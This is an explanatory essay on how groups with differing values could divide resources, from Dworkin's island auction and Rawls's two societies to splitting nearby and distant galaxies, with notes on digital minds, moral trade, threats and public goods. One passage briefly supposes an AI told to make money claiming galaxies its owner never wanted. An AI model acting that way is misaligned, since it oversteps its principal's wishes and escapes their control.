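At these prices the foresters get 0.72 points per clamshell from either forest or farmland, but only 0.13 from the harbour. They buy the whole forest for 75 and half the farmland for 25. The fishers buy the harbour and the other half of the farmland, so everything is sold and nobody has clamshells left. If the auctioneer had asked only 50 for the harbour, the fishers could have afforded all the farmland as well. The foresters would still have wanted some of it, so prices would have had to rise.

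The foresters end up with 950 hectares and the fishers with 60, yet each group values its own bundle at 72 points and the other's at 28. Neither group prefers the other's bundle because both bundles cost 100 clamshells, so either group could have bought the other's and chose not to. By the same logic, a tiny flat in Manhattan and a large ranch in Wyoming can be equal shares.

What a group gets also depends on what its neighbours want. Suppose the foresters change their minds and give the harbour 54 points, the forest 36 and the farmland 10. The price of the harbour rises to about 86, and each group buys half of it. The fishers now have the farmland and half the harbour. They value this share at 63 points, down from 72 for their previous share, although their tastes haven't changed. Dworkin thought this was right, because the price of a thing should reflect what other people give up when you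 take it.

A division can pass the envy test without being good. If the foresters and fishers simply cut each resource in half, neither would envy the other, but each would have 50 points instead of 72. Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, objects that Dworkin makes the envy test and the auction look conceptually connected when they are not. Dworkin imagined a divider who trades everything on the island for plovers' eggs and claret and then hands out identical baskets. Nobody could envy anyone, but a survivor who hated eggs and claret would have good reason to complain. The same could happen in space if one group turned every planet into computers and then offered half of them to a group that had wanted planets, so the auction has to take place before anyone processes the resources.

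The auction also works less well for groups than for individual castaways. A plot's value to a group depends on who gets the plot next door, so the fishers might bid for woodland they don't need just to keep an army away from the harbour. Someone also has to bid on each group's behalf. A fisher who would rather live among the foresters has no clamshells of their own, so the groups can pass the envy test even if many of their members would gladly swap. The test also doesn't help with values about how others behave, since the fishers could be content with their harbour and still be appalled by the felling of trees.

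Even after a perfect auction, one survivor's crops may fail while another's thrive, and the unlucky one will then prefer the other's bundle. Dworkin deals with this kind of luck through insurance. If everybody could have insured against crop failure at the same price, those who chose not to took a gamble, and that gamble counts as part of their bundle when bundles are compared. Nobody can buy insurance against a disability they were born with, so Dworkin asks what cover people would have bought on average if they hadn't known who would be disabled, and proposes funding that cover through taxes. Pomona College raises two objections, that nobody actually chose this policy and that the average policy may not pay enough to meet a disabled person's needs. Groups settling unknown planets could at least insure each other against ordinary bad luck, by promising in advance to help whichever group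 got a barren planet.

### Who gets the clamshells

Dworkin could give each castaway the same number of clamshells because he was dividing an island among individuals. When groups bid, their shares depend on how many clamshells each group starts with, which the auction can't determine.

Suppose one group has 100 members and another has 300. Each member of the small group needs twice as many resources to live decently, perhaps because of a chronic illness. The small group is also better armed and would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war. Four plausible rules for dividing resources between the groups give four different results.

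| Rule | Small group | Large group | How a group can increase its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per group | 50% | 50% | Split into several groups |
| Equal shares per head | 25% | 75% | Grow |
| Shares by need | 40% | 60% | Exaggerate its needs, or acquire more |
| Shares by existing power | 70% | 30% | Arm before the division |

Equal shares per group suit small groups and are easy to administer, but someone has to decide what counts as a group. Equal shares per person treat individuals alike and suit large groups. Shares by need help people who require more resources through no fault of their own, but it is hard to exclude those who merely have grand ambitions, since a group whose religion requires a cathedral the size of the Moon will also claim to need it.

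Dividing resources by power is the least attractive rule morally but the easiest to maintain. If each side would lose resources equal to a tenth of the total in a war, the small group can expect a net 60 per cent from fighting, and by Fearon's reasoning it will reject anything less. The other three rules all give it less, so they would need either a common authority to enforce them or a strong group that cares about fairness. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss weighting people's interests by their bargaining power and find it perilously close to "might makes right". They add that it gives no guidance to a strong party that wants to help weak ones.

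Their paper is mainly about AI systems that might have conscious experiences and interests of their own, and such minds make need an ambiguous standard too. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, using it for the digital minds would provide 120 times as much life. The rule of need in the table favours people who require more resources to support. A rule that sent resources wherever they did the most good would instead favour minds that require few, and humans could end up with almost nothing.

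### Growth under a per-head rule

Equal shares per head seem the fairest of the four rules to many people, but they have a serious defect. If the groups recalculate shares as populations change, one group's growth reduces the other's share. Suppose two groups of 100 people each hold half the resources, and one grows to 1,000 while the other stays the same size. The smaller group now makes up 100 of 1,100 people, so its share falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.

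If the total is fixed, each member of the growing group also has less than a fifth of what a person had before, but their group now controls 91 per cent of everything. If either group cares about its collective power, or wants there to be more people like itself, it has a reason to grow, and its neighbour then has a reason to keep up. Once both have grown tenfold, each group again controls 50 per cent, and each person has a tenth of what a person had at the start.

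Among humans this race would be slow, because a population growing at 1 per cent a year takes about 230 years to increase tenfold, which leaves plenty of time to renegotiate. Digital minds could copy themselves as fast as someone could supply hardware, and a population that doubled every month would grow tenfold in a little over three months. Shulman and Bostrom consider how this would affect a universal basic income. If digital minds had the same claim to it as humans, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the much lower running costs of a digital mind. Adjusting payments so that everyone benefited equally wouldn't save the humans either, since the money would go to keeping a digital mind running for another year instead of keeping a human alive for another day.

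Shulman and Bostrom accept that two beings with the same functions and the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist, and they don't conclude that digital minds should count for less. They ask what humans would do if humans could multiply as digital minds can. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably ration permits or require parents to post a bond large enough to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share one vote among all their copies. Such rules could apply to humans and digital minds alike. The groups could also extend them to resources, so that anyone who made nine copies would divide one share ten ways.

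Shares could also be fixed regardless of population. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds that get far more wellbeing from each unit than humans do, and 0.01 per cent to humans. A total utilitarian would find this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because total resources would be so vast. A per-head rule might give humans far more at first, but their share would shrink as the number of digital minds grew. Eight billion humans would get less than the fixed 0.01 per cent once there were more than about 80 trillion digital minds. A digital population that started at eight billion and doubled every month would pass that number in 14 months.

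### Rawls's two societies

Another problem with fixed shares is that groups that begin as equals will not stay equal. The American political philosopher John Rawls considered this in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his book on the principles that should govern relations between separate societies. These principles cover liberal societies and those he called "decent", which aren't liberal but respect basic human rights and don't attack others.

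In Rawls's first example, two such societies have the same wealth and the same number of people. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers a pastoral and leisurely life. Some decades later the industrial society is twice as rich, which would take about 35 years if its economy grew 2 percentage points faster. Rawls says that taxing it to give money to the pastoral society seems unacceptable, because both peoples were free to choose and got what they chose.

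Rawls's second example concerns population. Both societies begin with fairly high birth rates and treat women justly. In one, women do well in politics and business, and population growth gradually falls to zero. In the other, it stays high because of religious and social values that the women freely hold. As in the first example, the society whose population stopped growing ends up twice as rich, and Rawls thinks it owes the other nothing.

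Rawls thought that well-off peoples have a duty to assist any society too poor or badly organised to sustain decent institutions of its own. Once the society can sustain them, the payments can stop. He rejected a principle that would require payments for as long as one people was richer than another.

Rawls's view suits groups that want to live separately. A group that wants to farm by hand can do so without asking anyone to pay for it, and nobody has to work harder because a neighbour prefers leisure. If every difference in wealth created a debt, each group would have a stake in how its neighbours chose to live, and the groups would constantly audit one another.

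Rawls's view depends on two assumptions that may not hold here. He assumed that well-ordered peoples don't go to war with each other, so the pastoral society could watch its neighbour become twice as rich without fear. Abundance alone would not stop groups without this assurance from worrying about a richer neighbour. He also believed that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and hardly at all on its natural resources, citing Japan, which had prospered with few resources, and Argentina, which had struggled with many. If machines did nearly all the work, culture might matter much less and the supply of energy and materials much more. A society that started with a smaller share would then find it harder to catch up through thrift.

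### Children who did not choose

The strongest objection to Rawls is that many of the people who bear the consequences of a society's choices didn't make them. The pastoral society's grandchildren didn't choose leisure over saving, and the children of the fast-growing society didn't choose its birth rate. Tan (2001), in *Critical Notice*, reports that the political theorist Charles Beitz compared citizens who suffer from their country's past policies to children who suffer from their parents' choices. Nobody thinks such children deserve less concern because their parents were reckless. Tan adds that many adults had no say either, because they live in undemocratic societies or the policy was set before they were born.

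Rawls can hold the grandchildren to the decision only by treating the society as one continuous agent. He sees societies as moral agents that have their own interests and can bear responsibility over time, while his cosmopolitan critics start from individuals. Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, identifies this as the main theoretical difference between them. The libertarian Mises Review objects from the opposite side that Rawls thinks it wrong to tax an industrious country for the benefit of a leisurely one, yet his theory of justice within a society would allow taxing industrious people for the benefit of their leisurely neighbours. Redistributing less at home or more abroad would resolve the inconsistency, so pointing it out doesn't show which to do.

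Rawls seems right about the people who made the choice. Adults who knowingly chose leisure over wealth have no grounds for complaint when others end up richer. His argument weakens with each generation born afterwards, and faster if the children can't move to the richer society.

In *Each Child's Rights*, Tideman argues that every person has an equal right to land and natural resources, and that nobody forfeits it by having prolific parents. It would therefore be unjust to give the children of a fast-growing nation smaller shares. But their nation's faster growth increases what everybody else must set aside, so he thinks it owes the others compensation at the time it decides to grow. *Equality and the Duties of Procreators* (2002) defends a similar duty of parents to ensure that their children don't worsen others' position under principles of equality. The bond that Shulman and Bostrom suggest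 would be one way to collect the compensation.

This is fairer than leaving either the children or the neighbours with less, but the rule is hard to apply to groups that live apart. Somebody would have to count births and copies inside every territory, which for digital minds would mean inspecting the computers. If a group refused to pay, its children would still have full claims. Fixed territorial shares need no inspectors, because each group has to support its own growth from its own territory.

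*An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (Pogge, 1994), a response to an earlier version of Rawls's view, offers a less intrusive compromise. Pogge questions the idea that taxing a rich society takes away what is naturally its own. He argues that full ownership of the resources within one's borders is itself a rule that people chose, and that it burdens those with poor territory as much as a tax burdens those with rich territory. He would let each people control its resources while humanity as a whole keeps a "minority stake" in them. A people could leave its oil in the ground, but it would pay a tax on any oil it extracted, and the money would go to the world's poorest.

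Pogge proposed that the tax raise at most 1 per cent of world output, then about $270 billion a year, and calculated that $2 on each barrel of oil would raise roughly a sixth of that. He thought that today's enormous inequalities come from small advantages that compounded over centuries, so a small, steady correction might have prevented them. Among separate groups, an industrial society that took asteroids apart would pay much more than a pastoral one that left them alone, and the money could give the pastoral society's children a real choice about whether to live as their grandparents had.

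Enforcement is the weak point. Pogge wanted to avoid a world government, so he proposed that other countries collect unpaid tax through duties on the defaulter's trade. He expected this to work because most countries' imports and exports each came to between 10 and 50 per cent of their output. But groups that separated to have little to do with each other might hardly trade, leaving little to put duties on.

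### Why no fixed share is large enough

Even a vast share of resources for every group would only postpone these disputes if the groups kept growing at a steady rate, because they would eventually outgrow any finite share. At 1 per cent a year, a population multiplies a thousandfold in about 690 years. If a group would fill its territory in the year 3000, it would fill a territory a thousand times larger by about 3690. At the same rate, having all 20 billion galaxies that humanity might be able to affect, instead of one, would add only about 2,400 years. For a digital population that doubled every month, a share a thousand times larger would last another ten months.

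If a population grows by a fraction g each year, multiplying its share by k gives it ln k / ln(1 + g) more years of growth. Even a much more generous share adds little time, because the gain depends on the logarithm of k. Each further thousandfold increase adds only the same few centuries as the last one. The same is true for a constant population whose members each use 1 per cent more every year.

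A group cannot escape resource limits by continually claiming new space either. If it spreads outwards in every direction at a constant speed, the volume it has reached grows with the cube of time. After 300 years that volume is growing at 1 per cent a year, and its growth rate keeps falling. A population that kept growing at 1 per cent a year would eventually outgrow it, even if resources were spread evenly and nobody else was in the way.

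Steady growth therefore has to stop under any rule, but the rules differ in who has to stop and who becomes poorer if it continues too long. A group that keeps growing makes its own descendants poorer under fixed shares and everyone poorer under per-head shares. Fixed shares are better in this respect, since a group that controls its numbers keeps the benefit. But they are not safe, because a group that has grown tenfold on its own land may be more desperate than its neighbours and better able to take their land, and it may feel little bound by an agreement its great-grandparents signed.

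### Reserves for those who come later

If the people alive at the division take everything, later generations will have only what their own group passes on. The English philosopher John Locke held that a person may take unowned land only if they leave "enough and as good" for others. Pogge asks how many future generations this should cover. A fuel reserve divided equally among ten generations gives each a tenth, but among ten thousand it gives each almost nothing. If there is no last generation, each equal share is zero and nobody may use any of the fuel.

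A more practical rule limits how fast each generation may use up resources. If each uses 1 per cent of the fuel it inherits, about 37 per cent remains after a hundred generations. Each generation also has 1 per cent less to use than the one before, so to live as well it must get slightly more from every unit. That seems manageable while technology is still improving, but impossible once it has reached its limits. Groups that live on a flow of energy, such as starlight, have an easier task because using today's light does not reduce the amount available later.

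Dworkin's imaginary insurance offers one way to decide how much children should get beyond what their own group leaves them. People could ask what minimum they would insure for if they didn't know which group or generation they would be born into. But an insurer needs to estimate the number of claims, and the groups control that number by deciding how many children to have. A guaranteed minimum would need a bond, a quota or some other limit on growth, or a fast-copying group could drain the fund.

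Some future claimants won't be anyone's heirs in this sense, because they will belong to groups that don't exist yet. New religions will appear, old communities will split, and there may be kinds of minds that nobody at the original division had thought of. If every new group were entitled to a standard plot from a common reserve, existing groups would send out small colonies to collect more plots. It would be better to let people take their shares with them, so that if ten members of a group of 100 left to found their own, they would take a tenth of its resources. Splitting would then not increase the total resources the two groups held, and members would have the means to leave. But the parent group might have to give up land it had cultivated for centuries, so it would probably prefer to give the leavers their share from a reserve set aside for the purpose.

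Such a reserve would also let newcomers get something without reopening everybody else's borders. But it would be the largest undefended resource within reach. A group running out of room could occupy it and dare the others to object, and people who do not exist yet cannot defend their claim. Somebody would have to guard the reserve for centuries, and they would need to be strong enough to keep the groups out without wanting to take it for themselves.

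## Giving nearby and distant space to different values

Dworkin's foresters and fishers did well in their auction because they wanted different parts of the island. People may benefit in the same way from wanting different parts of space. Someone who wants to raise children near their own parents wants space on Earth, not in a galaxy two billion light years away. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible to exist has little reason to prefer the Earth to other matter, and nearly all matter is elsewhere.

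In *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Nardo (2025) proposes giving the Earth and its surroundings to "mundane" values, and the distant galaxies and the far future to "exotic" values. Mundane values are saturating, meaning that extra resources eventually add little. They mainly concern the next few generations and favor real places and bodies over simulated ones. Exotic values are linear, meaning that twice the resources are twice as good. They give all times equal weight and apply equally to minds that run on neurons or on computers. Many people hold some of each, so the proposal would assign some of a person's wishes to the region around Earth and others to the distant galaxies and far future.

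Nardo pictures the universe as an onion with ten layers. The innermost is today's world without factory farming or extreme poverty, where people still have ordinary jobs and go to parties at the weekend. Further out, people live for centuries, and beyond them are people who redesign their bodies or live in simulations. The outer layers contain minds that are no longer human, and then matter arranged to produce as much value as possible, perhaps with nobody to experience it. Nardo asks readers not to take the details too seriously.

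Moorhouse and MacAskill had described a simpler version a few months earlier. In their example, most people have common-sense moral views and turn the Milky Way into a utopia that suits them, while a smaller group of total utilitarians takes every other reachable galaxy. Each group gets almost the best future it could want. This could happen even if the utilitarians were a tiny minority, because the majority would be giving up galaxies it had little use for. Moorhouse and MacAskill used the example to show how much groups might gain from trade. Nardo quotes it and argues for the stronger claim that many ways of settling who gets what would lead to a division like this.

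The two kinds of value could also take turns, with mundane values having the universe for a million years and exotic values having it after that. Unlike a division of space, this arrangement would set a date when the mundane turn ends. Nardo rejects it because people with mundane values still care about their distant descendants, who would be alive when that date came, and about their holy places.

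Nardo would also build "firewalls" to stop information from the outer layers reaching the inner ones. People might struggle to care about ordinary life if they knew what was happening in other galaxies, and outsiders could change their values with arguments or tempting offers. But the firewalls would also keep out someone like Alexander's visiting teacher, who tells every child about the other islands, and people who don't know that the outer layers exist can't ask to move there. Nardo sees the injustice in this, since life in the inner layers would be worse by most measures of welfare, and suggests moving people outwards when they die if they would have agreed on reflection. That is a poor substitute for a right to leave, because people would have to wait until they died and somebody else would have to judge what each of them would have agreed to.

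### What each side gains

*Stratified Utopia* uses a small bargaining model to show why both sides might accept the division. Let x and y be the fractions of nearby and distant space, respectively, that go to the exotic side. Each side values all of its preferred region at 100 and all of the other region at 1. The mundane side's total is then 100(1 − x) + (1 − y), and the exotic side's is x + 100y.

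| Division | Mundane side | Exotic side |
|---|---|---|
| Each side gets half of both regions | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Mundane side gets nearby space, exotic side gets distant space | 100 | 100 |
| The reverse | 1 | 1 |

Starting from an equal split, each side gains 49.5 by trading its half of the region it hardly wants for the other side's half of the region it prefers. Two standard theories of bargaining lead to this outcome. Tomasik's example uses Nash's, and the other, by Kalai and Smorodinsky, gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get.

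Both sides can gain by specialising even if they start with unequal shares. If the mundane side began with 90 per cent of both regions, its holdings would be worth 90.9 and the exotic side's 10.1, so both would still gain. A side would lose only if it began with more than about 99 per cent of both regions. This supports Moorhouse and MacAskill's point about small minorities.

The gain depends on how much the two sides' preferences differ. If each side valued its preferred region at only 2 and the other region at 1, splitting each region equally would give each side 1.5, while specialising would give it 2. If each side valued both regions equally, specialising would gain them nothing.

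Suppose two groups have linear values and want the same galaxies, one to fill them with bliss and the other to fill them with copies of its founder. Each group values every galaxy it gets at 1 and every galaxy the other gets at 0. If there are 100 galaxies, an equal split gives each group 50, and any other split benefits one group by exactly as much as it hurts the other. It makes no difference which galaxies each group receives.

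The two groups might still find a use of galaxies that both liked. But as William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor point out in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), even a use that gave each group 99.999 per cent of what it wanted from every galaxy would be worth only about twice as much to it as having half the galaxies to itself. To gain a hundredfold, a hundred groups would have to find one use that was nearly ideal by all their standards.

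### Trade between moral views

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) named exchanges of this kind "moral trade", which he defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, while her friend Paul gives to the poor and thinks animals don't matter. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat, and each thinks the world is better for it. Opponents can trade too. Two colleagues who are about to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign can both give the money to Oxfam instead.

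Ord thought lack of trust was the main obstacle. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, though a contract can penalise cheating. She also has to trust that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. A contract can't establish that, and it's harder to check because Paul may not know himself.

Groups that swap territory mostly avoid this second difficulty. While a group holds the claim to a galaxy, nobody else can use it, even if the group had no plans for it, so giving up the claim is worth something to the others. Groups that instead trade promises about conduct, such as never keeping farm animals in a distant colony, have to verify both what happens there and what would have happened without the promise.

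A trade can also make the world worse by the values of people who took no part in it. If the mundane and exotic sides divide the universe between them, the outcome is worse for anyone who wants the distant galaxies left untouched. Ord expects such losses to be smaller than the gains as long as people of every moral view take part in trading, which is a good reason not to let two large factions decide the division alone.

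### How likely the division is

Nardo puts the chance of something like a stratified utopia at about 5 per cent, by multiplying the probabilities of four premises.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens | 50% |
| They still want different resources at that time | 45% |
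| The division lasts | 30% |

Nardo calls this a naive multiplication and later gave a reader a range of 5 to 10 per cent. Multiplying is correct only if each figure assumes that the premises above it hold, and some of them would probably hold together. For example, an AI system that could make binding commitments would help groups both reach an agreement and keep it. If the division had a 60 per cent chance of lasting once the other premises held, the product would be 10 per cent. The figures are one person's guesses, so they are most useful for showing where Nardo thinks the plan is weakest.

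In support of the first premise, Nardo considers several ways of dividing the universe, including a market, a negotiation, a war, and an autocrat who holds both kinds of values. The argument about war is the least convincing. Nardo expects each side to fight for the region it values most and leave the other alone. One reader of *Stratified Utopia* thought that a war would more probably end with the winner taking everything, which seems right. Everyone starts on or near the Earth, and nobody can send probes to another galaxy without using energy and factories in the solar system. A side that wants only distant galaxies would therefore have a reason to seize nearby space first, and might never give it back after winning.

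A peaceful decision could also give everything to one side. Under one simple rule for acting when unsure about morality, a person who is 51 per cent confident in an exotic theory and 49 per cent confident in a mundane one acts on the exotic theory alone. A ruler who followed this rule might give nothing to mundane values, even if they took those values seriously. A majority vote between factions could have the same result.

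The second premise fails if one side is much more powerful than the other, and newcomers could also upset the balance. An AI system accidentally built to maximise the number of paperclips would compete for the distant galaxies, and so would aliens. Nardo cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues in which humanity meets expanding alien civilisations after 200 million to 2 billion years and ends up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. Nardo worries that this could be too few even for mundane values, but 100,000 galaxies would be plenty for values that saturate at a human scale. The exotic side would bear the loss, because its values are linear.

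### If values change

The arrangement depends on people's mundane values not leading them to want distant space too. Nardo's evidence for this is partly introspective. When Nardo imagines learning that the universe is ten times larger than expected, the part of Nardo that enjoys parties isn't excited. Nardo admits that this reaction may be misleading, because people think about the universe in the abstract and might react differently if they were actually offered a galaxy.

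People might begin to compete for distant space without deciding to. Someone could tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, and it might claim galaxies that its owner never wanted. Other people might start to want distant space themselves. Physics doesn't single out any place or time, so people who spend years discussing the world with superintelligent advisers might lose their attachment to one planet. People who make friends with AI systems might come to care about minds that can live anywhere. If competition lasts long enough, groups that plan far ahead may displace those that don't.

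Nardo is less worried about people who want to outrank their neighbours, because they compare the value of their property, not its quantity. Rich people today don't show their status by the weight of what they own. If space near the Earth is scarce, a small plot there might carry more prestige than a thousand remote galaxies. This would keep status-seekers out of the exotic side's region, but they would still fight one another for the plots.

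The timing of the bargain matters a great deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a bargain made now could give many people most of what they want by providing goods they would soon have enough of. Once people are very rich, only their linear wants may remain, and those are much harder to satisfy.

This favours an early agreement, but an early agreement may bind people to wants they later outgrow. Someone who came to care about distant galaxies after reflection would already have given up their claim to them. Nardo thinks that person or their descendants might then try to take the galaxies back. This is one reason Nardo gives the division only a 30 per cent chance of lasting. Their success would depend on how hard it is to attack across such distances.

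Another reader objected that Nardo's layers sort values by how unconventional they are, when they should sort them by whether people care mainly about what is close to them in space and time. A person with a mechanical body might care deeply about living near the historical Earth, while a person with ordinary values might want vast numbers of happy, recognisably human people in distant galaxies. When someone asked whether people who wanted to live forever would have to leave the Earth, Nardo replied that a bargain might well require it, unless people with mundane values did not mind having immortal robots as neighbours. Those who had to leave would lose their home because their neighbours minded living near them, even if they took up no more room than before.

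The same reader expected many competing claims on the distant region. Many people want happy minds to exist on a very large scale, and they would not give most of the universe to projects that might contain no minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a rough guess that if 1 person in 1,000 had altruistic preferences about the universe at large, such people would make up about 1 in 100 of those with roughly linear preferences. The other 99 would want the galaxies for something else, so dividing near from distant space would leave most of the competition for distant space unresolved.

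### Sacred sites and opposed ideals

Nardo counts religious devotion as a reason to expect mundane values to stay near home, because believers accept no substitute for places such as Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges. But if two groups are devoted to the same place, no amount of distant space can compensate the group that loses it.

Nardo concedes this in reply to a reader. Some people would mourn if nobody rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make way for it. Either outcome would violate what Nardo calls the Nothing-To-Mourn Principle, that in the best future nobody should grieve for something they have lost.

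People sometimes share a holy place. After a Jewish extremist killed 29 Muslim worshippers at the Cave of the Patriarchs in Hebron in 1994, Israel divided the building between Jews and Muslims and gave each religion the whole of it for ten days a year. Soldiers guard the entrances. Sharing a site this way involves constant contact and an armed authority, so it is closer to the opposite of living separately. Groups that move to different galaxies would still need such an arrangement for every site they both revere.

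Other people's ideal worlds are harder still to accommodate. A reader imagined one person who sees the natural world as full of suffering and another who thinks life in a world managed entirely by AI would be torture for everyone in it. Each would regard the other's utopia as worse than nothing. Nardo replied that people who want to end the suffering of wild animals usually care about scale, so they should care far more about distant space than about the Earth. This helps less than it seems to, because an empty galaxy contains no suffering to prevent. Owning one does nothing for these people unless they can also influence what others do elsewhere, so they would want to trade territory for promises about how others behave. Nardo has no answer for someone who cares only about ending suffering on Earth, but expects such people to be rare.

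### How threats could destroy the gains

Ord noticed that moral trade can reward bad behaviour. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord thought this could reduce the benefits of trade but not make it harmful overall, because people would stop offering such deals if the deals made things worse. His argument is less reassuring when the other party can commit in advance to doing harm unless somebody pays.

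Moorhouse and MacAskill think threats could undo much of what bargaining achieves. In an ordinary trade, neither side wishes it had never met the other. But if Alice commits to mistreating animals unless Bob hands over resources, Bob would prefer a world without Alice whether or not he gives in.

In Nardo's model, the exotic side gets 100 from distant space. If a third party uses a threat to extract half of that side's galaxies, the exotic side is left with 50, slightly less than the 50.5 it would have had from an equal split without a bargain. It loses its whole gain from the bargain even though the threat is never carried out. People with stronger scruples would probably lose the most, since they are less likely to make threats themselves.

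Threats that groups do carry out may be much worse, and distance does not protect people who care how others behave. Suppose carrying out threats uses 1 per cent of all resources and the other 99 per cent goes to good ends. If a unit of harm counts as much as a unit of good, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98 per cent of the best possible. If harm counts 100 times as much, as it does on some moral views, the total is 99 − 100 = −1 per cent, which is worse than an empty universe.

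The groups could all agree to ban threats before they separate, but threats are hard to define. Suppose a group announces that it will raise billions of farm animals in its own galaxy unless others pay it not to. This is a trade much like Paul's if the group wants the meat, but a threat if it only wants the payment. To tell which, a court would have to decide what the group would have done if nobody had been willing to pay, which is the problem Ord found so hard to solve between friends. A group might even get around the ban by acquiring a taste for meat in advance, so that it really would raise the animals if nobody paid.

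The groups may also disagree about what counts as harm. People who want planets left untouched would see a new settlement as harm, and the settlers would see a ban on settling the same way. A rule against making things worse for others requires agreement on how things would normally be, which these groups don't have. Existing law avoids this problem by forbidding a list of recognised wrongs, such as threats of violence, blackmail and contracts signed under duress. But Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that it doesn't exclude every threat that would destroy something of value. They also doubt that every group would accept a law that did, and a group that expected to gain from threats would have good reason to refuse.

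A group could resolve never to pay anyone to refrain from anything. If others believed this, they would have less reason to threaten the group, but it would also lose honest trades like Victoria's with Paul.

### Easygoing owners, altruists and rivals

Two articles that Forethought published in 2026 consider what happens once space has owners. *The value of moral diversity* uses a model, suggested by MacAskill, in which three kinds of owner buy the universe at auction. Easygoing owners have saturating values and might want a pleasant Milky Way. Altruists, whom the article calls bodhisattvas after the Buddhist figures who devote themselves to saving others, have linear values and want to fill as much of the universe as they can with flourishing beings of many kinds. Rivals also have linear values, but want the galaxies for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched wilderness.

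The easygoing owners bid up the price of nearby space but leave the distant galaxies cheap, and the altruists and rivals divide those. If there are B altruists and R rivals, all equally rich, the altruists get B/(B + R) of the distant galaxies, so one altruist facing three rivals would get a quarter.

When altruists are rare, the outcome depends heavily on the number of owners. The middle column of the table gives the share of distant space that altruists can expect if 1 person in 10,000 is an altruist and 1 in 10,000 is a rival. The last column adds the article's further possibility that 1 owner in a million is a "destroyer" whose presence would reduce the value of everything to zero.

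| Number of owners | Altruists' expected share | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

With 100 owners, there is probably no altruist among them, so the distant galaxies go to rivals or to people with little use for them. As the number of owners grows very large, the altruists' share settles at one half, but the chance of including a destroyer keeps rising. The article gives only guesses for how common destroyers are, ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. Based on those guesses, it estimates that about 10,000 owners would be best. It also says a lone destroyer would probably fail, because the other owners could demand reliable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system.

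The model scores the future only by the altruists' standards, so a rival would measure success by the other half of the galaxies. The rates are also very uncertain, since the article's range for altruists runs from 1 person in 4 to 1 in a million. The model also treats owners as a random sample of humanity, although the members of a small group that seized power would probably be much more alike. But it does show that dividing near and distant space is easy because nearly everyone is easygoing. If a tenth of the owners were rivals, a handful of altruists would get almost nothing.

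### What separate owners neglect

*Moral public goods are a big deal* makes the less comfortable assumption that most owners have linear values and want different things. These owners may still share some values. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each assigns a value of 1 to using their own galaxy privately, for example by filling it with copies of themselves, which nobody else cares about. Each also assigns a value of 0.001 to every galaxy used for a good they all share, such as a civilisation of happy people.

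If each owner keeps their galaxy for private use, each gets a value of 1. They value a galaxy devoted to the shared good a thousand times less, at 0.001, but if all 1,000,000 owners give theirs, each gets 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. Everyone would then be a thousand times better off than if they had acted alone. At least 1,000 owners would have to take part for them to break even.

But an owner who gives up a galaxy alone loses 1 and gains only 0.001. An owner who keeps theirs while everyone else gives gets 1,000.999, slightly more than the 1,000 from joining in. Each would therefore rather leave the giving to the others, and if they all keep theirs, each ends up with 1. A peaceful separation could lose 99.9 per cent of the possible value this way, even if no owner ever harmed another.

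Governments solve this problem today with taxes. The article therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping one government, or a few, that can tax everyone for shared goods. It warns against a future of millions of independent territories with nobody to make them contribute. This reason for a common authority differs from Nozick's and Alexander's because it would apply even if nobody ever attacked anyone.

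Voluntary agreements to fund the shared good often fail. If a contract took effect only when every owner signed, a single refusal would defeat it. If it required only 90 per cent of them, each would hope to be among the 10 per cent who didn't pay. In Forethought's model of 1,000 people who each value spending on the shared good 1 per cent as much as spending on themselves, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good only 0.001 per cent as much, it almost never succeeds, even though each person would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900. People might also deliberately stop caring about the shared good so that nobody would ask them to pay. Agreements with several rounds, in which people can see who contributed earlier, may do better, but the researchers spent less time on them.

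The owners could set some galaxies aside for shared goods before anyone takes possession of the rest, so that they wouldn't have to collect taxes across a divided universe. Everyone would still be close enough to negotiate, and nobody could free-ride later by refusing to contribute. But they would need to agree on the shared goods at the start, and somebody would have to look after the galaxies set aside.

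A more speculative solution needs no government. The universe may be large enough to contain enormous numbers of minds that reason much as we do, though we could never contact them. Under a view called evidential decision theory, your choice is evidence about what those minds will choose. An owner who keeps a galaxy for private use should then expect many of them to do the same, and so gains nothing by leaving the giving to others. The article describes this as promising because it could lead even a dictator to fund shared goods. But it depends on a disputed theory of choice and on how closely such minds' decisions match, which the article's authors disagree about.

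The case for pooling resources is also weaker if people's values are not linear. Many people now seem to give a roughly fixed share of their money to good causes, even after learning that some charities achieve far more per dollar than others. Billionaires hold around $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away roughly $50 billion. If future owners behaved like this, an agreement that made the shared good a million times cheaper for each of them wouldn't lead them to spend any more on it.

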